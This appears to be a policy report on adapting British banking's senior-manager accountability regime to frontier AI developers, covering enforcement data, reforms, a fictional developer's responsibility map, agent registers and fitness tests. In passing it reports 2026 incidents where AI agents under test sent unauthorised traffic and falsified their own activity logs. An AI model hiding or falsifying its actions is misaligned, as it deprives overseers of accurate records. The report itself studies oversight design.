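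A review that began in 2023 drew 140 responses. The PRA's *CP18/25* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of respondents agreed that the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, 82 per cent that individual accountability supported the soundness and conduct of firms, and 75 per cent that the fitness requirements helped firms appoint qualified people. These respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. But many of them were lobbying for lighter rules and had reason to criticise the regime, which makes their support somewhat more convincing than the 2020 figures.

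The PRA's account of its daily work suggests how the regime could change behaviour without much punishment. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly send a bank a letter asking which senior manager will fix each problem they have found. Sam Woods, who headed the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask which senior manager was "on the hook" for each of its priorities, and what would happen to that manager's pay if the work was not done. An executive who receives such a letter knows that someone will ask about it again in six months. This approach depends on a supervisor who visits regularly and knows the firm, and no American agency has that role for AI developers.

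### Few investigations and very few sanctions

The consultancy Bovill used freedom of information requests to count the FCA's cases against senior managers. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020. It had closed 11 without action, and one had ended in a fine, for Jes Staley of Barclays. A later request revealed 64 investigations and still only one enforcement action, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*.

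The highest count of investigations is in City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, which reports that the FCA opened 68, closed 35 and issued final notices to two people over about seven years from 2017. A final notice is the FCA's formal record of a decision, such as a fine or a ban. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation in late 2020, when 16 were still open. Some people may appear in both counts, because the two regulators can investigate the same person together. The PRA noted that its early cases mostly concerned conduct under the older rules, which was a fair explanation in 2020 but becomes less convincing each year.

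Two sanctions from 35 closed cases is about 6 per cent, close to the chance assumed for the founder in the calculation above. That rate applies to people already under investigation, and an executive deciding whether to cut corners would also have to consider the chance of never being investigated.

Supporters of the regime can argue that there are few enforcement cases because executives who fear an investigation behave well. Supervisors can also settle a problem before it becomes a case, and the PRA describes its approach as led by supervision, not enforcement. Critics think the regulator opens cases slowly and rarely finishes them, so executives have learned not to worry. The PRA noticed that people were nervous about the regime when it began in 2016 but became less so as they got used to it, which is consistent with both explanations.

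One way to choose between them is to check whether companies kept breaking the rules, and they did. FStech's *FCA ‘closes 100 investigations’ without taking further action* reports a £39 million fine on Barclays for breaching money-laundering rules and a £44 million penalty on Nationwide Building Society for weak controls against financial crime. The Nationwide case covered October 2016 to July 2021, and its executives were under the regime throughout. Nationwide belongs to its members, so its customers bore the cost of the penalty.

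These cases make it hard to argue that the FCA had nobody to pursue, though they don't prove that deterrence failed, since there might have been more of them without the regime. The FCA also dropped 91 investigations of all kinds without action between March 2023 and March 2025, though it told the Financial Times that in some of them it had used supervisory measures or another authority had acted. The figures fit weak enforcement better than complete deterrence. Any improvement has probably come more from supervisors' questions than from fear of a fine.

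The FCA has responded by clearing out old cases and concentrating on those it considers most serious. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* shows that the FCA closed 36 operations in 2025/26, down from 81 the year before. It took enforcement action in 20 of them, down from 34, but the share that led to action rose from 42 to 56 per cent. These totals cover both companies and individuals. Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* reports that six of the 23 operations the FCA opened between June and December 2025 concerned only individuals, all over alleged "very serious" misconduct. If the change lasts, executives will have more to fear from an investigation but may be less likely to face one for a lesser breach.

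### What the rules cost and what Britain is changing

The heaviest burden has been certifying staff below the top tier every year. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's reply to 58 consultation responses, reports that large firms described thousands of individual assessments that take up the time of personnel staff, compliance officers and line managers. Several said the certificate had become a formality. Firms also complained about revising statements of responsibilities for trivial reasons, such as temporary cover for an absent colleague.

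The main complaint about the top tier was delay. A backlog of applications built up between 2021 and 2023, and firms said they were losing candidates while they waited. The regulators hired more staff and simplified their procedures. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports that the regulator's median decision time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

The government and both regulators have agreed to aim for a 50 per cent cut in the regime's burden, in two phases. The first took effect in April and July 2026 and made small changes that needed no new legislation. A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas previously it had to obtain the approval within that time. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) extended the validity of criminal records checks from three months to six. In *Our response to the HM Treasury,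 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)* (2025), the industry group TheCityUK had already complained that the proposals were not ambitious enough to reach 50 per cent.

The second phase is much larger. On 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed to end formal certification for staff below the top tier, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to make sure these employees were competent and suitable. For some senior management functions, a firm would vet the candidate itself and notify the regulator, without waiting for approval. The executive would have the same duties and face the same penalties as one approved by the regulator.

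The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 per cent of what they spend on complying with the regime. This implies that firms now spend roughly £434 million a year on compliance. The FCA estimates the one-off cost of switching at £61.7 million.

The FCA admits that the changes could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that firms would notify the regulator of appointees it would have rejected. A minority of respondents to the Treasury warned more specifically that a group's headquarters might press its British subsidiary to appoint an unsuitable person. That would be a serious risk with AI developers, since most would be foreign companies with a small British office. In the insurance market, by contrast, the Lloyd's Market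 Association called for faster implementation, according to Recamara (2026) in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*.

The changes depend on a bill that started in the House of Lords in May. By late November 2026 it had reached the Commons, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) lists amendments for debate in committee there. The regulators' consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The regulators expect to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half.

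Ministers are keeping the duties on the people at the top of firms and removing paperwork that reaches far down into them, so the British reforms don't reject personal accountability. The FCA is also extending the regime to cryptoassets. Simmons & Simmons report that it will apply in full to authorised cryptoasset firms, with minor modifications, and that the FCA dismissed the argument that their global markets make them a special case. A regime for frontier AI could leave out the certification tier from the start. It would cover perhaps a few dozen senior people, so its direct costs would be small compared with the cost of training a single model.

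### Caution, scapegoats and talent

Critics of personal liability often warn that executives will turn down risks worth taking. The New England study found no loss of investment where bankers had more at stake, and the British standard of reasonable steps is meant to protect executives who make honest mistakes. The PRA did find excess caution in hiring. Former employers must pass on a record of past conduct when someone changes jobs, and firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose record included an adverse comment. A minor lapse might then damage a career even without a penalty from a regulator.

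Personal accountability is meant to make AI executives more cautious about releasing dangerous models. But cautious people also avoid writing things down, and a chief executive who fears a ban might prefer not to commission a test whose result could be used as evidence. The public learned of several of the 2026 AI hacking incidents because the developers disclosed them, and an executive who expected personal punishment for each incident would have had a reason to disclose less. Legislators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents, although an executive with a lot to hide may still risk concealment.

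Scapegoating is a more serious objection. Regulators tend to pursue the cases they think they can win, as the Financial Services Authority did when it pursued one division head at HBOS and not the chief executive. In the worked example, a ban strongly deters the head of safety, but the founder decides when to release the model. A law that named only the head of safety would threaten the person with the least to gain from a release and the least power to stop it. It might also help the founder, who could blame the head of safety when things went wrong.

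The usual reply is that a named responsibility should go to whoever holds the power. Most firms in the PRA's survey thought individual responsibilities worked well alongside the board's collective responsibility, though a few described some tension. Some respondents to the Treasury warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far would overload the people left in them. Neither point fully answers the objection, because a founder with enough votes can influence a decision without appearing on any list of named responsibilities.

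The evidence on whether the regime makes recruitment harder is mixed. Most firms told the PRA that it had not stopped them from recruiting the people they needed. Some found it harder to attract candidates from information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere and partly because people outside finance did not know the rules. The PRA had too little data to say whether the regime had deterred outsiders. By 2025, several firms were telling the Treasury that the regime deterred international candidates, particularly Americans. They also blamed slow checks and British rules that delay bonuses, so it is hard to know how much accountability itself contributed.

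American technologists run most frontier developers. If Britain alone imposed these rules, a company could keep its important decision-makers in California and send somebody junior to London. If the United States imposed them on all of its developers, executives could not escape them by joining an American competitor. Some executives would leave the industry or move abroad, but the jobs pay extremely well and there are few comparable ones elsewhere.

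### Insurance and indemnities

A personal fine deters only if the person pays it. Companies commonly promise to cover their directors' legal liabilities, and they buy directors' and officers' insurance for the same purpose. If the company in the worked example paid the founder's $5 million fine, he would bear only 5 per cent of it, through the lower value of his shares. His expected cost would fall from $250,000 to $12,500.

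Financial regulators restrict who can pay an executive's fine. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms from paying FCA fines imposed on their employees or directors, and also forbids insurance against those fines. Insurance may still cover legal fees, which can exceed the fine when an investigation lasts for years. American rules also bar banks from paying civil penalties imposed on their officers.

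Ordinary American companies have more freedom to cover their officers' fines. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company do so in many cases brought by outsiders if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests. It also lets the company buy insurance for liabilities that it could not cover directly. If an AI law created personal fines without addressing indemnities, shareholders might therefore bear the cost.

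Even under a strict rule against reimbursing fines, a company can offer executives a higher salary to make up for the risk. But they get the extra salary whether or not the regulator ever imposes a fine, so they still gain just as much by avoiding one. For the New England bankers, by contrast, the protection of their wives' property was worth most when the bank collapsed, as an indemnity would be.

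A ban is much harder to pass on to the company than a fine. The company can soften a ban with a generous payment, but only the executive can serve it. This is a good reason to rely more on bans than on fines for hired executives. A ban from executive posts would change little for a controlling founder unless it also limited how he could use his votes.

### Where banks and AI developers differ

The gap between private gain and public harm is probably wider in AI than in banking, because the founders own more, the companies have grown faster, and the worst accidents could do more damage. Asking one named person to answer for each important risk should also work as well at an AI developer as at a bank. Whoever does the asking needs authority and the patience to follow up, but no special theory of how AI works.

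Failures by executives would be harder to detect at frontier AI companies than at banks. Banks report their capital, liquidity and losses using definitions that regulators have refined over decades, and supervisors can compare the figures with past records. If a trading desk exceeds its limit, the size and date of the breach are recorded. There is no equivalent measure of how dangerous a frontier model is, and each developer writes its own safety framework. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, which would make it very hard to show that an executive had ignored the danger. Without better measures, or many more people inside the companies, the probability in the formula would start lower than the FCA's.

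According to Simmons & Simmons, the Mills Review found that the Senior Managers Regime comes under strain as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. A named manager may be clearly accountable for a system but struggle to show that any human meaningfully controlled it. The review covered financial firms that use AI, but the same difficulty would affect the companies that build it, and more severely if they let AI agents do much of the research.

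Banks also fail often enough for regulators to learn from their failures and for other bankers to notice what happens to the people involved. A regulator of frontier AI could not wait for a series of catastrophes to establish a pattern of sanctions. To deter executives, it would have to act on failures that happen before anyone is hurt but can still be measured and dated, such as a promised test that the company never ran or a written warning that the chief executive received but did not answer.

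## Deciding who is covered and what each person answers for

If a company fails to run a test, a regulator can punish an executive for it only if running the test was that executive's job. British banks assign responsibilities in advance, through a procedure that starts with a list of senior posts and ends with a chart of the whole firm. A frontier AI developer could follow most of this procedure, but some of the people behind its most dangerous choices hold no executive post.

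### The banking procedure

The regulators first list the senior management functions. At a bank these include the chair, the chief executive, the heads of finance, risk and internal audit, and the person who oversees compliance. Some functions depend on size. When the regime started, the head of a business division needed approval only if the division had at least £10 billion in assets and brought in more than a fifth of the bank's revenue. A catch-all function covers anyone else with overall responsibility for part of the business, so a bank can't avoid approval by giving a powerful person an unusual title.

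The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, which are tasks they consider too important to leave unassigned, such as defending the bank against financial crime and keeping the responsibilities map up to date. The bank gives each task to a senior manager with enough authority to carry it out, and then makes someone responsible for everything else it does.

Each senior manager then needs a statement of responsibilities. The main guidance on writing one is the FCA's *FG19/2* (2019), which covers firms that only the FCA regulates. JD Supra notes that the FCA thought the draft might also help banks and insurers. The lawyers McKee, Whittaker and Millar (2019) list the faults the FCA warns about: vagueness about how people share a responsibility, thin descriptions of roles, and circular reporting lines, where two managers might each report to the other. The firm's responsibilities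 map also shows its committees, usually in a mix of diagrams and text.

The bank can compare the statements to look for activities that nobody owns or that two people own. People may share a responsibility when there is a good reason, such as a job share, but each person then normally answers for all of it.

When someone leaves or takes on new duties, the bank revises the documents and tells the regulator. It also has to keep the old versions, because investigations usually concern events from a year or two earlier. British firms complain about having to make trivial revisions. An AI regime could avoid these by requiring a new statement only when the power to make a decision moves from one person to another.

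### Seven decisions at an invented developer

Pellworth is a fictional frontier developer in California with 2,000 staff and a small subsidiary in London. Its founder has given up his executive post but still holds 60 per cent of the votes, and a hired chief executive runs the company. Its first allocation of responsibilities might look like this.

| Decision | Owner | What the owner answers for |
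|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Head of research | Every run above a set amount of computing power, including the training data and the tests planned along the way |
| Internal use of a new model | Chief technology officer | Which staff and systems may use the model before release, and after which tests |
| Public release | Chief executive | The decision to release, and any decision to overrule an objection |
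| Permissions given to AI agents | Chief technology officer | What agents may read, change and connect to |
| Security of model weights | Head of security | Protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outsiders and from staff |
| Incident reporting | Head of safety | Recognising incidents and reporting them on time |
| Accuracy of statements to regulators | General counsel | Whether what the company tells them is true and complete |

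At Pellworth, six people share seven responsibilities, and each person runs the teams that do the work. The chief executive answers for public release because nobody else can overrule both the sales and safety staff. The head of safety answers for incident reporting because the chief technology officer would often be reporting his own engineers' mistakes.

This table leaves a gap, because a model under test is not yet in internal use or on sale. The OpenAI and Anthropic models behind the 2026 hacking incidents were still in training or under test, Anthropic's in an outside evaluator's environment (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). In a similar case, Pellworth's chief technology officer could argue that whoever ran the test was responsible for the agents' permissions. His statement should therefore cover agents from the first test onwards, including tests at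 contractors.

The same events show a weakness in the incident row. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report incidents would not have helped in May, because no one thought an incident had occurred. The head of safety also needs to answer for following up unexplained behaviour.

These duties also overlap, because an incident report is itself a statement to a regulator. Pellworth could have the head of safety decide when to report and the general counsel check the facts. If the checking isn't finished by the deadline, the head of safety would send the report anyway and mark what is still uncertain. Without a rule like this, each could blame the other for a late report.

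Here is a bad statement of responsibilities for Pellworth's head of safety:

> Leads safety at Pellworth. Works with research and product teams to promote responsible development. Shares responsibility for release decisions with the Release Committee.

And here is a better one:

> The head of safety chooses and runs the tests that the safety framework requires before each public release, and gives the chief executive the results in writing at least five working days before the planned date. They may postpone a release until the tests are complete. Only the chief executive may overrule a postponement, in writing and with reasons, and the head of safety sends a copy to the board that day. The head of safety also investigates unexplained model behaviour, decides what counts as an incident and reports incidents on time. They do not answer for the decision to release, which is the chief executive's.

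An outsider could not check anything in the bad version. It also leaves the head of safety partly answerable for a release that she may have voted against. The better version gives an investigator documents and dates to look for. It also protects her, because if the chief executive overrides her decision to postpone a release, the override carries the chief executive's signature. A statement this exact can still miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so Pellworth would need to add a general responsibility for safety testing, much as a bank assigns responsibility for whole areas of its business as well as particular tasks.

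### Parent companies and controllers

The managing director of Pellworth's London subsidiary has no say over what the company trains. A regulator could also require approval for the chief executive and head of research in California, using the British function that covers influential people elsewhere in a corporate group. Google DeepMind would be an easier case because its headquarters are in London, though its parent, Alphabet, is in California.

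For people at a parent company, the test could be whether they can start, stop or overrule one of the seven decisions. A rule that covered everyone with some influence would be too broad, because it would include the finance director who approves the annual budget.

Pellworth's founder passes that test easily, yet he appears nowhere in the table. Suppose he telephones the chief executive before every launch and she does what he suggests. The term in British company law for someone like this is "shadow director", meaning a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. An AI statute could likewise treat such a person as holding a senior management function, whatever his title. His influence would be hard to prove, because a telephone call leaves little trace. Legislators could partly solve this by requiring each owner to record any instruction from a controller about the decisions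 in the table. Making it a breach to leave one out would give the chief executive a reason of her own to write the call down.

British law separately requires anyone acquiring 10 per cent or more of a bank to get the regulator's approval. This lets the regulator vet a bank's controllers, but it doesn't make them accountable for anything. Larry Page and Sergey Brin sit on Alphabet's board, so a regime that included directors would cover them without a special rule for controllers.

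### Committees and research leads

Pellworth will probably want a committee to consider each release, which is fine as long as one member answers for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the decision to a rocket launch, in which the controllers at each station answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. On this model, several people can hold a release, but only one can approve it and must answer for approving it. More vetoes mean more delay, and some people will use them to win unrelated arguments, so a hold should require a written reason.

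Research leads are a harder case. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and they want records of the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Some of the people making these choices may be fairly junior.

Requiring approval for every research lead might increase Pellworth's list from six people to sixty, too many for the regulator to know each of them well. Leaving them all out would make it easy for the head of research to say she never heard about the choice that mattered. Banks deal with a similar problem through the size threshold for heads of divisions. For AI companies, the power to waive or change a safety test is probably a better trigger than computing power, the obvious equivalent of size. Computing power is a poor measure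 of danger because an engineer can retrain a finished model to ignore its safety training with a tiny fraction of the computing power that built it. A research lead who can waive or change a test without anyone's agreement should be on the list. The rest can stay under the head of research, provided she keeps a record of what they decide.

### A name on every decision

A statement of responsibilities assigns a type of decision to a person. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a record that names the person responsible for each consequential decision, written before anyone acts on that decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The outcome would be added later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that names anyone who overrode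 a warning but not the person who gave it.

The challenge has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. An example to follow is the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. AI developers would struggle to meet the condition on pay, because many of their staff own shares in the company and gain from a successful launch. Paying a few designated challengers entirely in cash would help, though it might make the job harder to fill.

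The paper proposes a register of AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Another system must keep the log of what the agent did, because the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they advise treating that figure as rough. At Pellworth, the chief technology officer would answer for the register as a whole and individual engineers for their own entries. A developer running thousands of short-lived agents would probably have to register them by type.

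The paper describes how its ideas fail when a company adopts only half of them. If a record can't lead to a correction or a penalty, "the name is decoration". If staff write up the challenge after the decision, the file shows that somebody disagreed but not that the disagreement could have changed anything. Heavy personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. To address this, the paper proposes that reviewers judge how a person reached the decision instead of how it turned out, which is close to the British standard of reasonable steps. It acknowledges that some failures will not trace back to any one person. The register also has an obvious weakness, because a busy owner may renew every agent without looking.

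Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. Their main evidence is a collection of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls. They say nearly all of these began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The collection shows that a small start is possible, but not how often small starts succeed, because the authors chose the examples. Still, their first request is modest. They ask developers to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told of an override. The last two items would be a worthwhile addition to the banks' version.

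### Who answers for AI inside a bank

British financial firms have already had to decide who is responsible for AI, though as users rather than developers. The regulators raised the subject in a 2022 discussion paper, the Bank of England's *DP5/22*. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA consulted on one option, a new prescribed responsibility for AI. The industry opposed a dedicated senior manager for AI and the regulators came to agree, according to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* by FD Capital, a recruitment firm. The FCA still plans no extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including the Senior Managers Regime.

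This is a reasonable choice for a bank, which may use AI to assess loans, detect fraud and answer customers. A single head of AI would have to answer for systems in departments that somebody else runs. The executive in charge of lending should answer for bad lending decisions whether a clerk or a model made them. The disadvantage is that the executive may not realise they are accountable for the model's decisions. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain more clearly who should be accountable for harm caused through AI. It wanted practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

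The FCA's board commissioned July's Mills Review from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. The review drew on 140 written submissions, none of which argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, according to Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. Mills recommended no new senior management function. He set out five levels of AI autonomy and found the regime robust at the lower three, where the human's role ranges from asking for help to guiding an AI that leads the work. The regime comes under strain at the top two, where the human is either an "approver", who signs off key steps in work the AI has prepared, or an "observer", who only monitors an AI as it carries out approved actions. At these levels, it may be hard even to identify which senior manager was responsible.

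Kirk and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn that firms are unlikely to satisfy the regime merely by asserting that a person remains in the loop. They advise firms to write down what that person is supposed to do and when they can intervene, and to update statements of responsibilities as the AI takes over more of the work.

The FCA published the guidance on 19 October as a collection of good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), a press notice, summed up the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers expect the FCA to respond with supervision and enforcement over failings it detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings do little to clarify what the regulator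 expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

A month later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which confirmed that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management even when an outside company supplies the technology, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FCA has been consistent about who is accountable, but much less specific about what a senior manager responsible for a highly autonomous system has to do. Unclear accountability at firms that have been under the regime for years suggests that general duties alone don't establish who is responsible for what.

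A single "AI responsibility" would be even less useful at a frontier developer, because it would cover practically everything the company does. British experience supports dividing responsibility by decision, as Pellworth does. The five levels could also help Pellworth with its agents. When the chief technology officer moves an agent from preparing work for approval to acting under observation, his statement of responsibilities should change before the agent's permissions do.

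The November document could bring some AI developers at least partly under the existing regime. Business Quarter reports that technology companies may need authorisation if their agents give regulated financial advice or arrange financial products. If Pellworth's London subsidiary were authorised to give such advice, its senior managers would need statements of responsibilities like those at any other adviser. Those statements would cover the financial service but not the training of the model behind it.

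### The safety chief who cannot stop a release

The most likely way for a developer to defeat the procedure is to name a head of safety, give her a long list of responsibilities and leave the decisions with someone else. She would then be the obvious scapegoat after an accident.

An outsider could not have known from Paul Moore's job title at the bank HBOS, or Jan Leike's at OpenAI, how much either man could actually stop. Moore, a former head of regulatory risk, told MPs in 2009 that HBOS had dismissed him after he warned its board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS rejected his account and cited a review it had commissioned from the accountants KPMG. Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

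A regulator could find some of the signs just by requesting documents. If Pellworth announces launch dates before the tests finish, and the dates never move, the tests probably aren't affecting the decision to launch. The safety team's budget is another sign, particularly if the head of research can cut the team's computing power without asking anyone. The regulator should also find out who sets the head of safety's pay and who can dismiss her.

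Rosenbacke and colleagues would count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than how often somebody stopped a release. The number of stops is hard to interpret, because frequent stops may mean that the safety team is alert or that the researchers are careless, and an absence of stops may mean that the models were safe or that nobody dared to object. But if the head of safety objected to eight releases out of ten and none of them changed as a result, she has very little power.

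They also want developers to test the stop under independent observation, or to admit that nobody has used or tested it. On a day that only the observers know in advance, Pellworth's head of safety could order engineers to suspend an internal model, and the observers could time how long it takes. If the engineers call the chief executive for permission first, the responsibilities map is wrong. A drill can't show whether the head of safety would give the same order a week before a launch worth billions of dollars, so the regulator would still need the record of real objections.

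Interviews take less effort than a drill. A supervisor could interview the head of safety, the head of research and a few engineers separately, ask each of them who can stop the next release, and compare their answers with the map. If they name the chief executive or the founder, the regulator should not accept the head of safety's statement until Pellworth gives her the power it describes or moves the responsibility to the person who has that power.

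## Testing whether a leader is fit for the role

Once a developer has assigned each decision to a person, someone has to judge whether that person is fit to make it. In British banking, the employer judges first and the regulators then check. Formal refusals are extremely rare, although the regulators turn away more people than the refusal figures show.

### A British approval, step by step

Before a bank applies to have someone approved, it must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper. The FCA Handbook's *FIT 1.2 Introduction* restates this legal duty. The bank asks every relevant employer from the past six years for a reference. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 85 per cent of firms said the references they received were always or mostly good enough to judge a candidate by, though some firms that received many references doubted their usefulness. The bank also needs a recent criminal records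 check, though since April 2026 it has been able to skip this for someone moving within the firm or its group, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

The bank then submits the application, including its reasons for choosing the candidate. The candidate countersigns the application, so both vouch that it is complete. The Bank of England tells firms to disclose anything that might be relevant to a candidate's fitness and warns that it may treat an omission as evidence of current dishonesty. A candidate can therefore be rejected for hiding an old mistake that would not have been disqualifying on its own.

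Under section 61 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper for the function they would perform. The burden of proof is on the applicant. For the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), honesty includes the candidate's reputation and ability to comply with the rules, competence means having the skills for the job, wherever the candidate acquired them, and financial soundness concerns the candidate's own finances.

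How closely the regulator examines a candidate depends on the role and the firm. According to the FCA's *How we assess senior management function applications*, an officer may give a candidate for a small firm a fairly light check if nothing looks wrong. At large listed firms, the FCA is likely to interview anyone who wants to be chief executive, chair, chief risk officer, head of compliance or senior independent director. It tells candidates the topics in advance, which can include the firm's business model, risk controls and culture.

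In one disputed case, the FCA interviewed a candidate for a very senior role twice in 2018, with a different panel each time. The second panel worked from prepared questions, each with a range of acceptable answers, and had feedback from the supervisors of other firms where the candidate held posts. It noted that the candidate had done more research since the first interview, but it still found the answers too thin on matters such as the risks of moving to new IT systems. The candidate complained of interruptions and said the panel had seemed content with the answers at the time. The Complaints Commissioner (2020), who independently reviews complaints about the financial regulators, read the transcript and found the process reasonable and thorough.

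The three-month limit for a decision also pauses for an interview. HM Treasury plans to shorten the limit to two months. That would change little in practice, because 98.1 per cent of decisions on senior managers already met the shorter deadline, according to the FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26*.

Section 61 also lets the regulator attach conditions to an approval or limit how long it lasts. The PRA found that it had used these options much less than it had expected. One likely reason is that each triggers a formal notice procedure, which the Treasury now plans to relax. Before refusing a candidate, the regulator must send a warning notice with its reasons and consider any reply. The candidate can take a final refusal to a tribunal.

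### Eurozone boards, and owners without a job title

The European Central Bank (ECB) vets the directors of the eurozone's largest banks. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets out five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and collective suitability. Some of these are more exact than their British equivalents. For example, the ECB normally presumes that ten years of recent experience in banking or finance is enough for a chief executive, and asks for further justification if the candidate has less. EU law also limits how many boards a director of a significant bank can sit on. Someone with an executive directorship may generally hold only two non-executive ones as well, though all posts in the same corporate group count as one.

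Collective suitability means that the board as a whole must have the knowledge the bank needs, so one director can make up for what another lacks. This criterion would suit an AI developer, where few people understand model training, computer security and corporate governance equally well. It is also the easiest criterion to abuse, because a weak candidate can use a colleague's strengths to excuse their own gaps.

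Controllers face a separate test. In both Britain and the EU, a buyer needs approval to acquire 10 per cent of a bank, and again at 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The regulator considers the buyer's reputation and finances and the people the buyer would put in charge. British regulators have 60 working days from a complete notification to decide, and can pause the assessment once, for up to 30 days.

Britain's gambling regulator also looks at smaller shareholders. The Gambling Commission's *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* asks an applicant to name everyone who holds 3 per cent or more, and the Commission runs further checks on anyone with more than 10 per cent. The Commission can also consider shadow directors and the ultimate owners behind a trust or nominee. Some respondents objected that public companies do not choose their shareholders and wanted the test to focus on the board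 and management. The Commission refused to treat public and private companies differently, though it said its checks would be proportionate to the risk.

A threshold for frontier developers has to count votes as well as shares, as the British banking test does, because some founders hold far more votes than shares. The banking test applies when somebody buys a stake, but founders already hold theirs, so an AI law would also need to test existing controllers.

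### How often the test stops anyone

The PRA refused no candidates in its first five years running the new regime. The Bank of England (2021) disclosed that the PRA had the power to refuse but had "never been put in a position" where it had to. The FCA (2021) reported three refusals between 2016 and 2020, all in 2020. Under the older Approved Persons Regime, the regulator refused 30 of about 227,000 applications in nearly six years, according to COVER's *Regulator approves 99.9% of workers since financial crisis*.

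| Regulator and period | Applications | Withdrawn | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Authority, April 2007 to end of 2012 | About 227,000 | As many as 1,850 in one year | 30 |
| PRA, March 2016 to end of 2020 | 6,013 | 471 | 0 |
| FCA, 2016 to 2020 | 16,577 | 1,101 | 3 |

These very low refusal figures leave out most of the people the test stops. The FCA's *Our refusal process* explains that a case officer will often give the firm applying informal feedback before recommending a refusal. If the firm then withdraws the application, the case ends without a warning notice or any published decision. Firms have good reason to withdraw, because they need to fill the job and a dispute with the regulator could take months. The candidate has to consent to the withdrawal and can ask the FCA to finish the assessment without the firm, but few people would gain much from approval for a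 job no longer on offer.

Complaints to the Commissioner show how an application can fail without being counted as a refusal. In January 2020, the FCA told a firm that it was "minded to refuse" an application for a customer-facing role below the top tier. The firm withdrew the application, which also ended the job offer (Complaints Commissioner, 2021). In an earlier case, an employer received a second letter of this kind about the same person and again withdrew without contesting it (Complaints Commissioner, 2018).

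Some withdrawals have nothing to do with fitness. A candidate may take another job, or the firm may reorganise. The FCA's figures do not separate these withdrawals from the rest, so they give only a range for the share of applications it stopped. Between 2016 and 2020 that share was at least 0.02 per cent, counting refusals alone, and at most 6.7 per cent, counting every withdrawal as well. The true share is probably nearer the top, but nobody outside the FCA can tell. In 2024/25, 92 per cent of applications succeeded and firms withdrew most of the others, according to the FCA's *Theme 1*.

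Neither figure counts the people firms never put forward because they expected a problem. Some would have been bad appointments, but others may just have had unusual careers. Several people told the PRA they feared that firms would propose candidates similar to their existing executives because those were easier to get approved.

A regulator of frontier AI could easily improve on these statistics by publishing how many applications companies withdrew after it raised a concern. Because the industry has so few senior people, the regulator might have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying anyone.

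### The chair who did not know the size of the bank

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former Labour councillor, became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. He had worked in banking for about four years, around 1970. The Financial Services Authority approved him after an interview of about 90 minutes. Clive Adamson, one of the officials involved, later told MPs that the regulator had relied on two deputy chairs with banking experience to make up for Flowers's lack of experience.

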